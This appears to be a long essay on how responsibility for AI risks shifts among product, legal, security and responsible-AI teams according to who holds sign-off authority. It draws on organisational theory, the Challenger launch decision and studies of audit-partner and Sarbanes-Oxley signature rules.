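# Who comes to own AI risk inside companies: sign-off authority and the fate of safety and ethics teams

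## What it means to own AI risk inside a company

Companies that build or use AI systems divide the job of preventing harm among many teams, including engineers, lawyers, security staff and, in larger firms, specialists in AI ethics or safety. A team owns an AI risk if it answers for a particular harm. A company may specify in writing which team that is, but its staff may act differently. One claim is that, in practice, responsibility falls to whichever team must approve a release, whether or not that team can reduce the risk. Testing this claim requires a more precise definition of "owning" a risk, because the word can mean many things even in an ordinary product launch.

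### A chatbot and its reviewers

Suppose a consumer technology company is about to launch a chatbot that answers questions from the public. One risk is that a user asks how much of a painkiller she can take with another medicine, and the chatbot confidently gives her a dangerous dose.

Six groups look at the chatbot before launch. The product team decides what it is for and when it ships, and the team's engineers adjust the underlying model. Legal staff read the terms of use and estimate what a court or regulator could make the company pay for. Privacy staff check what happens to the conversations. Security staff try to trick the chatbot into leaking data or ignoring its instructions. Policy staff write the rules on what it may say, and in many companies they also deal with governments. The responsible AI team, which companies used to call AI ethics, works on fairness, privacy, transparency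 and social harm from AI products. It tests whether the chatbot's answers mislead or mistreat people.

Reviews like these are routine at large companies. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) counts nearly 2,500 of them for generative AI products and features in the year to June 2026. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) says companies should also involve operations, user experience, marketing and sales.

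Owning the risk of a wrong dose might mean writing test questions about medicines, finding the bad answers and getting the model changed. In this company, the responsible AI team does most of this work. Owning the risk might instead mean having the power to stop the release. Legal has that power and the responsible AI team does not, because the company's launch software blocks the chatbot from going live until a lawyer has recorded an approval. An approval that a product, model or change needs before it can go ahead is called a sign-off.

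Being answerable to outsiders is a separate matter. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) gives a much-used definition from political science, in which an actor must explain and justify his conduct to a forum that can question and judge him, and he may face consequences. Publishing information is not enough, because nobody in particular is then asking the questions. For the chatbot, the forum may be a regulator, a court or a newspaper, and the policy staff draft the replies. In 2025, a Meta spokesman had to disown chatbot rules that the company's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved, according to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids, report shows*.

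Finally, after a user is hospitalized, the chief executive blames and removes the product manager who pushed for an early launch. The responsible AI team did the work, the legal team could have stopped the release, the policy team answered for it, and the product team took the blame, even though nobody broke a rule.

The International Organization for Standardization defines a risk owner as a "person or entity with the accountability and authority to manage a risk", and the IADC Lexicon's entry *Risk Owner* reproduces this wording for the drilling industry. The definition assumes that whoever is accountable also has authority, which obscures cases where they don't. It is safer to distinguish between two kinds of owner. The assigned owner is the person or team that a policy, law or organisation chart names as responsible. The de facto owner is whoever in practice does the work on the risk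 or gets the blame for it. A risk can have two de facto owners, since one person or team may do the work while another gets the blame. It also helps to consider a team's mandate, meaning its recognised task and the authority, staff and access it has to carry out that task. A responsible AI team with a broad task, three employees and no sign-off authority has a thin mandate.

Philosophers and lawyers divide responsibility somewhat differently. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) follow the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart in separating causing an event, having a role with duties, being legally liable and being morally responsible. Doing the work is close to their role responsibility. They have no separate category for the power to stop a release, but they do ask that a duty be practically achievable for the person who bears it.

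They count a person as a cause of an outcome if her act was a necessary element in a set of conditions sufficient to produce it. The lawyer's approval meets this test because the chatbot could not have launched without it. Moral responsibility requires more, including that she could reasonably have foreseen the result, and she may not have been able to if nobody showed her the medicine tests. So a signature can make someone a documented cause of a harm for which she deserves little blame. Porter and colleagues also discuss the "moral crumple zone", in which the human operator nearest to an automated system, such as a clinician who follows a faulty AI recommendation, is unfairly blamed for a failure of the whole system. An approving team doesn't operate the system, but it could be blamed in a similar way because it was the last check before the harm and its failure to intervene is easy to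 see.

### The three lines of defence

Companies in many industries try to settle in advance who owns a risk by using the "three lines of defence" model, which regulators began recommending after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. The first line is the operating teams, who deliver the product and own its risks. The second line is specialists who advise, monitor and challenge those teams. The third line is internal audit, which checks the first two and reports to the board.

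The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), which publishes the standard version of the three lines model, revised it in 2020. The revision treats the lines as roles, so one team may hold roles in two of them. But responsibility for managing risk stays with the people who deliver the product, however many compliance or security specialists a company employs.

*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) applies the three lines model to AI companies. The first line would start with the manager of each AI product at a large technology company, or the lead of each research project at a research laboratory. Above them, one executive, such as the chief technology officer, would own the risk. Schuett prefers one executive to two because sharing ownership weakens it. Risk management, legal and compliance would form the second line. Internal audit would form the third, perhaps with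 help from an independent ethics board, and laboratories without auditors would have to appoint some.

The scheme assigns the chatbot's dosage risk to the product manager. Legal staff and the technical safety, ethics and policy teams are harder to place. Schuett puts legal staff in the second line only if they have a supporting role without decision power, such as writing opinions. If they are responsible for ensuring compliance, they belong in the first line. A lawyer who must sign off on the launch is therefore more than an adviser, even if the organization chart shows her as one. The technical safety, ethics and policy teams may know most about what the chatbot will say, but they have no firm place in the scheme. Schuett notes that they could do second-line work but rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management, and he tentatively advises companies not to give them that work.

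The scheme is meant to close gaps, which Schuett says can open in several ways. A risk may have no owner, two teams may each assume that the other owns it, or its owner may lack the expertise, information or time to manage it. *What's my role?* (2024), on safety-critical AI systems, cites a similar list of failures, in which a responsibility is left unassigned, falls to two parties at once, or is assigned to someone who does not know they have it.

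Critics of the three lines reply that more overseers can mean less responsibility. Schuett quotes one version of the complaint: "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". Others object that second-line staff are too close to the people making the profits, or lack the skill to challenge them. Schuett found no high-quality study showing whether the scheme reduces risk.

In 2022 he also saw no sign that AI companies had adopted it. Official guidance has since moved closer to his view. The European Union AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) for general-purpose models assigns risk ownership to executives who run research or product, and assigns support and monitoring to an executive who runs neither. A job title still does not always show whether its holder owns the risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found it unclear whether Anthropic's Responsible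 Scaling Officer owns all the company's AI risks or only advises on them.

### The drift hypothesis

The discussion so far has been about who should own a risk. The drift hypothesis is that, in practice, responsibility for a risk with no settled owner moves to the team whose sign-off a release needs. It is based on theories of how organisations divide work and avoid blame. It has three parts, each of which could be true without the others.

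1. The work moves. Legal staff start keeping the list of medicine questions and chasing engineers for fixes, or hire somebody to do so.
2. The blame moves. After the user is harmed, the internal review asks why legal approved the launch, and passes over why the model gave that answer.
3. The signing team redefines the risk in its own terms. For lawyers a dangerous dose becomes a legal exposure, and a disclaimer telling users to consult a doctor may settle it, although the dose on the screen is the same as before.

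The redefinition would be different if someone else signed off. Security staff would ask whether an attacker could force the chatbot to give harmful advice, and might pay less attention to ordinary users who get such advice just by asking. Product managers would watch a metric, such as the share of medical conversations that end in a complaint. That metric would at first miss a user who took the wrong dose in good faith, because that user would complain later, if at all.

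In Bovens's terms, legal starts as a forum when it is the signing team, because the product team has to explain itself to legal, which may refuse. If the blame moves to legal, it becomes the actor and has to justify its approval to somebody else.

As stated, the hypothesis has two weaknesses. First, it covers only risks with "no settled owner", so anyone who decides after the event whether the owner was settled can explain away any counterexample. The test has to be set in advance, and it is whether a named person had the task, with staff and authority, before the trouble began. Second, several teams may hold a sign-off. If all six reviewers can block the chatbot, the hypothesis does not identify which of them the risk goes to, unless one adds that the last approval counts most, or the one that is hardest to get. That addition would need its own evidence.

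### Four rivals

Something other than signing off might determine who is responsible for a risk. The table shows who would own the dosage risk under each explanation, and what evidence would distinguish the explanations.

| Responsibility follows | Where the dosage risk ends up | Telling observation |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-off (drift) | Legal, which must approve the launch | Ownership moves when the company gives the sign-off to another team |
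| Expertise | Responsible AI, which understands the answers | Ownership stays put when the sign-off moves |
| Power and budget | The team with the most staff and the chief executive's ear, probably product | Ownership moves after a reorganisation, with the sign-off unchanged |
| Legal liability | Whoever handles claims and fines, probably legal | Ownership moves when the law changes, with the sign-off unchanged |
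| Nothing: it settles nowhere | No team for long | Staff name different owners, and the work stays undone |

Lawyers often hold both the sign-off and the exposure, so when they end up owning the risk, we can't tell which of the two led to it. A better test would be a company where only the privacy team must sign, because of an old rule about personal data. Privacy staff have no special knowledge of medicines, seldom have the largest budget and do not handle injury claims. If they still ended up with the medicine tests, the natural explanation would be that the work had drifted to the team that must sign.

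Some recent writers argue that responsibility ends up with no one. *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams* (2026) lists four candidates for responsibility when an AI agent, a system that takes actions on its own, causes harm: the model, whoever wrote its instructions, the owner of the tool it used and the manager who approved the action. The paper adds that "no standard RACI cleanly resolves it". A RACI is a chart of who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed.

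*Deconstructing the Myth of the AI Risk Owner* (Minard and Mellendorf, 2026) goes further and rejects the search for a single owner. Minard and Mellendorf want companies to decide in advance who can stop what, and under which conditions. They quote remarks from a webinar with financial services leaders, including that "no one wants to sign off on risk" and that "compliance is left holding the bag". The complaint about compliance sounds like drift, but the reluctance to sign complicates that reading, since teams that expect to be blamed for what they sign have a reason not to sign. Minard and Mellendorf work for Crowe, a consultancy that sells help with AI governance, and the few quotations they chose are not enough to decide between the two explanations.

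### Why there is no direct test

A direct test would compare how many companies handled the same kind of risk when they differed only in which team had to sign off. It would record who did the work, who took the blame and how staff described the problem. This would be hard to do because companies do not assign sign-offs at random and rarely publish the records.

The available evidence is indirect. Written rules and company frameworks identify assigned owners but contain almost nothing about de facto ones. Surveys usually rely on one person to describe a whole company, and "responsible" on a questionnaire could have any of the four meanings. Interview studies get closer to daily work, but they collect opinions when they ask staff where accountability lies. *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) asked this, and a marketing manager and a security engineer may have different reasons for their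 answers.

Histories of safety and ethics teams show work changing hands, but they come largely from journalists and former employees, and a company that closes a team may be saving money or changing its strategy. Incident investigations trace decisions in detail, but only for releases that went wrong, so they are more useful for assigning blame than for identifying the work that prevented harm elsewhere. The closest thing to an experiment comes from other fields, where legislators required auditors, finance chiefs or security heads to sign. That requirement came from outside the company, which helps to separate its effect from that of expertise or budget. The comparison is still loose, because accountants have agreed standards for a set of accounts and there is no equivalent for everything a chatbot may say.

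## Why responsibility might follow the power to approve

The drift hypothesis is that a risk nobody owns moves to the team whose sign-off a release needs. It draws on six older theories about how organisations divide work and blame. The theorists wrote about lawyers, personnel offices, schools, public officials, auditors and pilots, and none of them argued that responsibility follows sign-off authority. Some of their arguments give reason to expect that it does, while others give reason to expect a different outcome.

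### Why a team might want the risk

In *Jurisdictional Conflicts* (1986), a study of American and English lawyers since the late nineteenth century, the sociologist Andrew Abbott complained that earlier scholars had studied how professions organise themselves but ignored who controls the work. In *The System of Professions* (1988), he built a general model of why occupations fight over work.

A profession has jurisdiction over a problem when others accept its right to diagnose a case, reason about what the case calls for, and treat it. Professions claim this right in court, before the public and in the workplace. When a new technology or law creates a problem that no profession holds, neighbouring professions try to describe it as a variety of something they already treat. *The professions as an object of study* (2008) quotes a passage in which Abbott says any occupation can obtain a licence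 or write an ethics code, but only abstract knowledge lets it redefine its problems and take over new ones, as medicine did with alcoholism. The contest over a new problem ends in a settlement, in which a profession may win outright, split the work with a rival, supervise the rival, or keep only a right to advise.

A chatbot that gives out dangerous drug doses is a problem of this kind. Lawyers can call it product liability, security staff a vulnerability, and the responsible AI team harm to users. Abbott would expect the risk to go to whichever team persuades executives that its description is right and its remedy works. Sign-off authority helps a team do this, because it is a claim to the problem that management has already accepted. But executives may also give that authority to a team because it has already won the work. The same team would then hold both the sign-off and the responsibility,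 but the sign-off would not be the reason it became responsible.

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, gives a reason why compliance staff so often win responsibility. *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance* (1990) traced personnel practices in 52 organisations using event-history analysis, a method for estimating what makes an event more likely at a given time. It found that the civil rights mandates of the 1960s made arbitrary treatment of employees look illegitimate, and that employers responded by expanding due process. Her 1992 article explained how a vague law produces this response. According to the summary in Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law*, Congress banned discrimination without clearly defining it, so employers had to work out what it meant and how to measure compliance. Personnel officers and lawyers responded by creating written rules, special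 offices and complaint procedures. In later work, Edelman argued that judges came to treat the existence of such procedures as evidence of fair treatment, sometimes without asking whether they worked.

For AI, the sequence would begin with a law that requires "appropriate" risk management. Compliance staff would turn that requirement into a review form that ends with an approval, other companies would copy the form, and a court would eventually accept a completed one as proof of reasonable care. By then the approving team would own the risk in a strong sense, because it would have decided what counts as dealing with it. Of the six theories, this one comes closest to the drift hypothesis's claim that the signing team redefines the risk. But it depends on courts deferring to company practice, which they can do only after years of decided cases.

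### Approvals that change nothing

John Meyer and Brian Rowan also start from an organisation's need to look legitimate, but they expect less to come of it. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), they argued that many formal structures exist because society expects a proper organisation to have them. Adopting these structures brings legitimacy and resources and helps the organisation survive. But the structures often fit the daily work badly, and enforcing them would cause trouble, so managers let the work proceed independently of them, which is called decoupling. In one of their illustrations, hospitals treat patients but do not promise to cure them. Meyer and Rowan found that people relied on a "logic of confidence and good faith" instead of inspection, assuming that their colleagues were doing their jobs.

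A company that behaved this way would set up a responsible AI office and a release approval process because customers and regulators expect them. Reviewers would approve what engineers had already decided to ship. The organisation chart would name an owner for the dosage problem, but the engineers would do the work on it, or nobody would. This could happen without anyone lying, because the reviewers may sincerely believe that someone else has tested the medicine answers.

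Meyer and Rowan offer the most awkward alternative to the drift hypothesis, in which the sign-off exists but has no effect on who does the work. If a company opens its records, their claim is fairly easy to check by comparing what reviewers asked for with what the company shipped.

### Where the blame goes

Assigning blame inside an organisation runs into what the political theorist Dennis Thompson calls the problem of many hands. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, Thompson (1980) argues that so many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. He thinks two common answers, blaming whoever is at the top of the hierarchy and blaming the whole group, distort what responsibility means. He would ask whether each person's act or omission helped to cause the outcome, and whether she acted knowingly and freely. An official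 may reply to the first question that somebody else would have done it anyway, and to the second that she did not know.

Thompson writes about who deserves blame and doesn't predict who will get it, but the problem he describes suggests an answer. If everyone who contributed to the chatbot has a plausible excuse, an angry public or a hurried chief executive will want a simpler rule, such as blaming whoever signed off. Thompson would resist that rule. According to a review of his book *Restoring Responsibility*, he puts most of the responsibility on the people who designed the institution, and judges junior officials by what an average official could have achieved in their place. By that standard, the executives who made the lawyer the only person able to stop the launch would be more responsible than the lawyer.

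The philosophers Braham and van Hees, who refined the idea, distinguish a responsibility void, where nobody is responsible for the outcome, from fragmented responsibility, where different people are responsible for different features of it. An AI release could easily lead to fragmented responsibility. The engineers would answer for the wrong dose, legal for the weak disclaimer and product for the early release date. If a survey asked each team whether it was responsible, several would honestly answer yes.

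In *The Risk Management of Everything* (2004), Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, examines how people act when they expect to be blamed. He distinguishes primary risk from secondary risk. For an auditor, the primary risk is that a client's accounts are materially wrong, and the secondary risk is that the auditor loses money or reputation as a result. Power argues that when outsiders demand more accountability, organisations respond with internal controls that assign each category of risk to somebody and leave a trail of documents. Individuals then worry about being caught out of compliance, and protect themselves in time they could have spent on the primary risk.

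Power cites press predictions that British accountants and lawyers would file "defensive" reports under new money-laundering rules, and he notes that university references had become so bland that employers hired consultants to check on graduates. He does not blame the individuals, since protecting themselves is rational for each of them, and for that reason none can end the practice alone. The lecture offers examples but no measurements, so it cannot show how much effort is diverted. Applied to the chatbot, it suggests that the lawyer would ask for more paperwork, narrow the wording of what she approves, and perhaps try to pass the decision to a committee, without changing the risk of a wrong dose.

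Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) reached a related conclusion from accidents in *Moral Crumple Zones*. She argues that the nearest operator protects the technology's reputation by taking the blame, and she calls this role a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a key tank. The operators misread the situation and shut off pumps they needed, and newspapers reported human error. Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009, killing 228 people, after ice blocked its airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving control to pilots who had little practice flying without it. American news coverage focused on the pilots, although Airbus had known of the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors.

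In Elish's aviation case, American regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and its "final authority", and courts have upheld this even as computers took over most of the flying. This is close to the drift hypothesis's account of blame. Elish also describes the Therac-25, a 1980s radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error, but the technicians who ran it escaped blame. They could not have known that anything was wrong, and investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer when the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose. Elish therefore expects crumple zones to form mainly just after a well-publicised accident.

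She applies the idea to the test driver in a fatal Uber crash, but not to people who approve products. Extending it to them is reasonable up to a point. A lawyer who signs off on a chatbot decides whether it launches and so has more control than the Air France pilots had, but cannot make its answers correct.

### When teams compete for a risk and when they avoid it

Abbott expects teams to seek control of a new risk, because professions gain income and standing from the problems they control. Power expects teams to avoid it, because professionals mostly stand to lose by taking it on. Both may be right under different conditions, since they consider different incentives.

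A review of Abbott's book, also titled *The system of professions*, describes the contest as one over solvable problems. A team has a reason to claim a risk when it can treat it, when others can see the treatment work, and when staff and budget come with the job. It has a reason to refuse when failures are rare, severe and public, when one named person has to sign, and when nobody has agreed what a careful reviewer should have done. Power stresses that last condition. He wants the public to accept that a reasonable judgement can turn out wrong, and where it doesn't, a team has little reason to sign. Privacy staff might therefore compete to review how a chatbot stores conversations, for which they have established tests, but refuse to approve its medical answers.

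Timing could matter too. Teams are more likely to compete for ownership of AI risk in the field's early years, when new money is arriving and few people have lost their jobs over it. After the first scandal, the same teams might argue that the risk belongs to someone else. Minard and Mellendorf heard from financial services leaders that no one wants to sign off on risk, which fits this later stage.

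A team can also take on the work while avoiding the blame, by writing the AI policy, training the engineers and sitting on the review committee but making sure that another team signs. Abbott's advisory settlement would describe this position well. If this is common, the work and the blame go to different teams instead of both moving to the approver.

### The night before the Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber-like O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the two booster rockets, and hot gas escaped through it. The contractor Morton Thiokol made the boosters for NASA.

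NASA approved launches through a chain of written certifications. Contractors certified their own hardware, NASA project managers endorsed the result, and the papers went up through two more levels. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986) found that Joseph Kilminster, a Thiokol vice president, had certified the boosters on 9 January. Six days later he and Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, signed an endorsement. Neither document mentioned the O-rings, although NASA had classed them since 1982 as a part with no backup whose failure could be fatal, and Mulloy had waived a formal launch constraint on them for six flights in a row.

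On 27 January, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that the temperature in Florida would be about 26°F at launch. Cold stiffens the rings and slows their sealing. On the coldest earlier launch, with the rings at an estimated 53°F, more soot had blown past them than on any other flight. Allan McDonald, the director of the rocket motor project and Thiokol's senior representative in Florida, asked a colleague in Utah to involve Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, because he wanted engineers, not programme managers, to make the decision.

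The sociologist Diane Vaughan counted thirty-four people at three sites on the teleconference that evening (*Targets for Firefighting Safety*, 1997). Lund recommended against launching below 53°F. Mulloy turned to Kilminster, who said he could not recommend a launch against his engineers' advice. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, was "appalled" by the recommendation but said he would not launch over Thiokol's objection, so at that point the contractor had a veto.

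Kilminster asked for five minutes off the line, and the Thiokol group took about thirty. Jerry Mason, the senior executive in the room, said they had to make a management decision. He told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The engineer Roger Boisjoly, who kept arguing against the launch, recalled in an account on the Online Ethics Center site that only four executives voted. Kilminster then went back on the line and recommended launching, and Hardy asked for the recommendation in writing.

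McDonald told Mulloy that he would not sign the letter and that it would have to come from the plant. McDonald's notes, which the Presidential Commission printed with its hearings, show that he pressed for a delay because of the seals, ice on the launch pad and seas too rough for the recovery ships. NASA staff told him that these were not his problems. He also said that he would not want to explain the decision to a board of inquiry. Kilminster's signed fax, which arrived at 11:27 p.m., recommended a launch and set no minimum temperature.

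Accounts differ on whose signature NASA expected. A KPBS obituary of McDonald (2021) described signing the form as his job, and the Los Angeles Times' *Overruling of Engineers for Shuttle Probed* reported soon after the accident that he usually signed. Mulloy testified that he knew of no request for McDonald to sign and that Kilminster signed all flight readiness papers. Either way, Thiokol could veto the launch, but McDonald's refusal to sign could not stop it because another Thiokol manager could sign in his place.

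The fax met Hardy's condition and let Mulloy treat the argument as closed, but it did not establish whether the O-rings would seal at 26°F. When Mulloy spoke to the shuttle programme manager about the recovery ships at about 11:30 p.m., he left out the dispute over the rings. Lund later testified that Thiokol normally had to show that a booster was ready. This time, he said, its staff had found themselves trying to prove that it would fail, and they couldn't.

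The signature also did not mean that Thiokol's engineers agreed. Vaughan reports that during the break, people at the other two sites expected a cancellation, and Marshall's top decision maker was listing whom to call. When Kilminster came back and recommended launching, a Marshall manager asked for further comments and nobody spoke. People in Alabama and Florida did not know that the engineers in Utah still objected.

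Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, drew on an archive of more than 122,000 pages and concluded that the managers behind the Challenger launch had followed the rules, not broken them under schedule pressure as the commission described. A waiver at NASA was a signed record that an extra review had taken place. Over several years, managers and engineers together had accepted growing O-ring damage as normal, and the engineers who objected to the launch on 27 January had themselves recommended earlier flights. Formal review did little to interrupt this. Day-long arguments and thick packages of charts at the lowest level of review shrank to two pages and ten minutes at the top level. On her reading, the signatures accurately recorded that people had followed a procedure, but the procedure did not catch the danger.

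By Vaughan's account, the official investigation focused on middle managers at Marshall, who had accepted Thiokol's recommendation and passed the boosters as ready, rather than on the man who signed the fax. These managers were approvers too, so blaming them partly fits the drift hypothesis. But the more senior officials who gave the final approval received little blame, because the commission found that nobody had told them of the engineers' opposition. Ignorance of this kind is one of the excuses Thompson examines. The senior officials' treatment counts against any version of the hypothesis in which blame goes to whoever approves last.

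### What would count against each theory

All six theories can be made to fit that night. McDonald and Mason disagreed over whether the decision belonged to engineers or managers, which is the kind of contest over jurisdiction Abbott describes. Hardy's request for a letter and McDonald's remark about a board of inquiry both look like Power's management of secondary risk, although McDonald was also trying to delay the launch. The certificates that omitted the O-rings could illustrate decoupling. The middle managers could, at a stretch, be called a moral crumple zone, although they had far more control than Elish's operators.

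The same thing can happen with AI. If the legal team takes over a risk, we can say it competed for it. If it declines, we can say it was avoiding blame, and if it signs off and nothing changes, we can say the company has decoupled its policy from its work. Theories this flexible are of little use unless someone states in advance what they rule out, so the table lists observations that would be hard for each theory to explain.

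| Theory | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Abbott | A new AI risk comes with a budget and a known remedy, and no team asks for it |
| Edelman | Courts give companies no credit for their review procedures and look only at how the product behaved |
| Meyer and Rowan | Reviewers regularly change or stop releases, including ones that no outsider is watching |
| Thompson | Investigators can usually trace a harm to one or two people who knew of it and could have prevented it |
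| Power | Staff who must sign by name start testing products more, and their written opinions stay frank |
| Elish | Early coverage of AI accidents blames designers and executives as often as the nearest person |

The entry for Thompson tests only his description of large organisations, because no observation could refute his view of who deserves blame. The evidence behind the theories is also uneven. Edelman had data on 52 organisations. Elish chose famous accidents, where a crumple zone was more likely to appear, and then looked for an exception.

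Vaughan's research shows that a theory of this sort can fail. She began with the commission's view that NASA's managers had broken the rules, and closely examined the three most controversial apparent violations. In the thirteenth month she found that the actions had complied with NASA's rules, so she rejected the hypothesis. She could test it because NASA had kept its procedures and risk assessments from before the accident, and a commission with legal powers had made them public. A similar check on an AI release would need a record of who asked for the sign-off, what the signer saw and what changed before launch.

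## What happened when laws made someone sign: auditing, finance and security

Outside AI, several laws and regulators have required a particular person to sign, and researchers have sometimes been able to compare the work before and after the requirement took effect. Audit research comes closest to an experiment. The evidence from finance and security is less rigorous, but it shows more about who ends up with the work and the blame once somebody has signed.

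### Audit partners who signed their own names

An audit firm checks a company's accounts and issues a report on them. One senior accountant, the engagement partner, leads the audit. British partners used to sign the report only in the firm's name, but the Companies Act required them to sign personally for financial years ending in April 2009 or later.

In *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, Carcello and Li (2013) compared British audits in the year before the signature requirement with those in the year after. They also compared British companies with companies in the United States and elsewhere in Europe, where the rules had not changed. Audit quality can't be observed directly, so they used several indirect measures, including abnormal accruals. A company's profit depends partly on estimates, such as how many customers will eventually pay, and abnormal accruals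 are the part of these estimates that a statistical model cannot explain by the company's circumstances. Large abnormal accruals suggest that managers are adjusting the profit figure and that the auditor is letting them.

After the signature rule, abnormal accruals fell and fewer companies narrowly met an earnings threshold. More companies received qualified audit reports, in which the auditor records a reservation, and reported earnings became more informative to investors. Average audit fees rose slightly, from $475,900 to $477,000, but the increase was statistically significant after Carcello and Li controlled for differences between clients and auditors.

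These results favour the view that a personal signature makes people more careful, but the signature's effect is hard to isolate because Britain introduced other audit and reporting requirements at about the same time and the data come from the financial crisis. The PCAOB, the American regulator of audit firms, acknowledged both problems in its 2016 notice of a similar rule. A second British study, *Does the Requirement of an Engagement Partner Signature Improve Financial Analysts’ Information* (2017), used companies in France, Germany and the Netherlands as controls because partners there had been signing for at least two years. More analysts followed British companies after the change, and their forecasts became more accurate. The comparison accounts for shocks common to all four countries, but not for reforms that only Britain adopted.

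The Netherlands had introduced a signature rule earlier, and Blay and colleagues (2014) found no substantial change in audit quality there. They suggested that Dutch auditors may already have been careful enough.

### The American rule

American audit firms spent years resisting a requirement that partners sign audit reports in their own names. The PCAOB first raised the idea in 2009, arguing that "the act of signing itself" would make partners feel more accountable. The firms replied that partners already had reputations to protect, and that personal liability would make them do unnecessary work and avoid difficult judgements. In 2011 the regulator proposed printing the partner's name in the audit report without a signature. By 2015 it had settled for naming the partner in a separate document, Form AP, which the firm files on the regulator's website up to 35 days after the audit report first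 appears in a public filing. Partners still sign only the firm's name. Steven Harris, a board member who wanted a signature, called the form a compromise. The firms worried much less about it because it exposed partners to less legal risk.

In *What's in a Name?*, Cunningham, Li, Stein and colleagues (2019) studied the first months of the rule, which took effect on 31 January 2017. Chan Li also co-wrote the British study. The researchers compared each company with itself a year earlier. Depending on the measure, the sample had between 2,203 and 3,226 companies with audit reports signed from 31 January to 29 June 2017.

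In this simple comparison, the rule seemed to have mixed effects. Abnormal accruals and a score that predicts misstated accounts both fell, but auditors' opinions on companies' internal controls looked wrong more often, and fees rose. The researchers then used a difference-in-differences design, which subtracts the change in a control group from the change in the affected group. This should remove any improvement in audits that was happening everywhere for some other reason.

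The first control group was assembled by hand from large companies that had posted recordings or transcripts of their shareholder meetings. These often named the audit partner, in which case Form AP revealed nothing new. The second group was companies whose audit reports were signed in the seven months before the rule began. The third was British companies, whose audit partners had been signing since 2009.

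Eight of nine measures of audit quality showed no statistically significant effect relative to the first two groups, but companies did recognise bad news in their earnings sooner. Fees rose by about four percent relative to companies that had already named their partners, but not relative to either of the other groups. Accruals may also have fallen at companies with weak internal controls or a high risk of being sued, though the results were not consistent across measures.

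The American null result was precise enough to make an effect as large as the British one unlikely. In the comparison with companies that had already named their partners, the 95 percent confidence interval for abnormal accruals ran from −0.019 to 0.014. The corresponding British estimate, from 2,104 observations, was −0.041, more than twice the largest reduction in the American interval. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Investors Care Who Led the Audit?* (2024) notes that other early research found no significant market reaction when the forms appeared.

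### Why Britain and America differed

The signature may explain part of the difference between the British and American results, but not all of it, because Dutch partners also signed, without any measurable improvement. British partners signed the audit report, which investors read, while American partners were only listed on a website through Form AP, which few investors look up. Partners also sign while they can still ask for more evidence.

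American partners may also have had less room to improve, because they already faced inspections, personal sanctions and private lawsuits. Britain does not allow the class actions that make American litigation expensive. If accountability has diminishing returns, adding a name in America would achieve little. Cunningham and colleagues could not separate this explanation from the weakness of the form. A third possibility is that the British estimate is too high because it includes the effects of the other reforms. Some improvements in the American researchers' simple comparison disappeared once they added controls, which is a reason to take that possibility seriously, although Carcello and Li also had control groups.

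The audit studies are a limited test of the drift hypothesis because the engagement partner already led the audit, knew the client and could order more tests. The law publicly identified an existing owner of the risk rather than creating a new one. The studies therefore provide little evidence about what happens when the signer is a lawyer who cannot change the product. They do suggest that even a signer with expertise and control may not work very differently once her name is public. The long negotiation over Form AP is also evidence about signers' incentives, because the people who were going to be named used their influence to limit the consequences for themselves.

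### Whether signing makes people honest

The PCAOB's argument about the act of signing resembled a claim from psychology that became much better known. Shu, Mazar, Gino and colleagues (2012) claimed in *Signing at the Beginning Makes Ethics Salient* that people report more honestly when they sign a form at the top, before filling it in, than at the bottom. In two laboratory experiments, participants solved puzzles for money and reported their own earnings and expenses. In a field experiment, customers of a car insurer reported their mileage, and those who signed first reported driving about ten percent more. Because higher mileage tends to raise premiums, the researchers took this as a sign of honesty.

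The finding appealed to governments and companies because moving a signature line costs almost nothing. But the same five authors, with two others, later failed to reproduce it (Kristal, Whillans, Bazerman and colleagues, 2020). Signing first made no difference to honesty in five related experiments with 4,559 participants, or in a direct repeat, with 1,235 participants, of one of the original laboratory experiments.

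In 2021, the research blog Data Colada showed that somebody had fabricated the insurance data. The reported mileages were spread almost evenly between zero and 50,000, with hardly any above that, whereas real drivers' mileages cluster around typical distances. The journal *PNAS* retracted the 2012 paper that September. Data Colada later reported signs of tampering in one of the laboratory experiments as well.

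All of these experiments mainly tested where a signature should go, so discrediting them does not prove that requiring one is useless. It does remove a popular reason to expect that signing by itself improves conduct. If British audits did improve, partners' fear for their reputations is a more likely cause than any moral effect of signing.

### Chief executives who collected other people's signatures

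After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 302 requires a public company's chief executive and chief financial officer to personally certify its quarterly and annual reports and the procedures that produced them. Neither can check every sale, lease and lawsuit in a large company, so they began asking the managers below them to sign statements, known as sub-certifications, about their own areas.

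The law does not require these. Companies adopted them partly to let chief executives and finance chiefs "breathe a little easier", according to Compliance Week. The law firm Carter Ledyard & Milburn's note *SOX302 Certifications* (2020) said that executives were "seeking refuge" in the statements, which had grown longer and more complex every year since the Act. It added that shareholders had tried without success to use an inaccurate certification as evidence that an executive intended to deceive them. In private lawsuits, at least, the risk that executives were protecting themselves against had thus turned out smaller than they feared.

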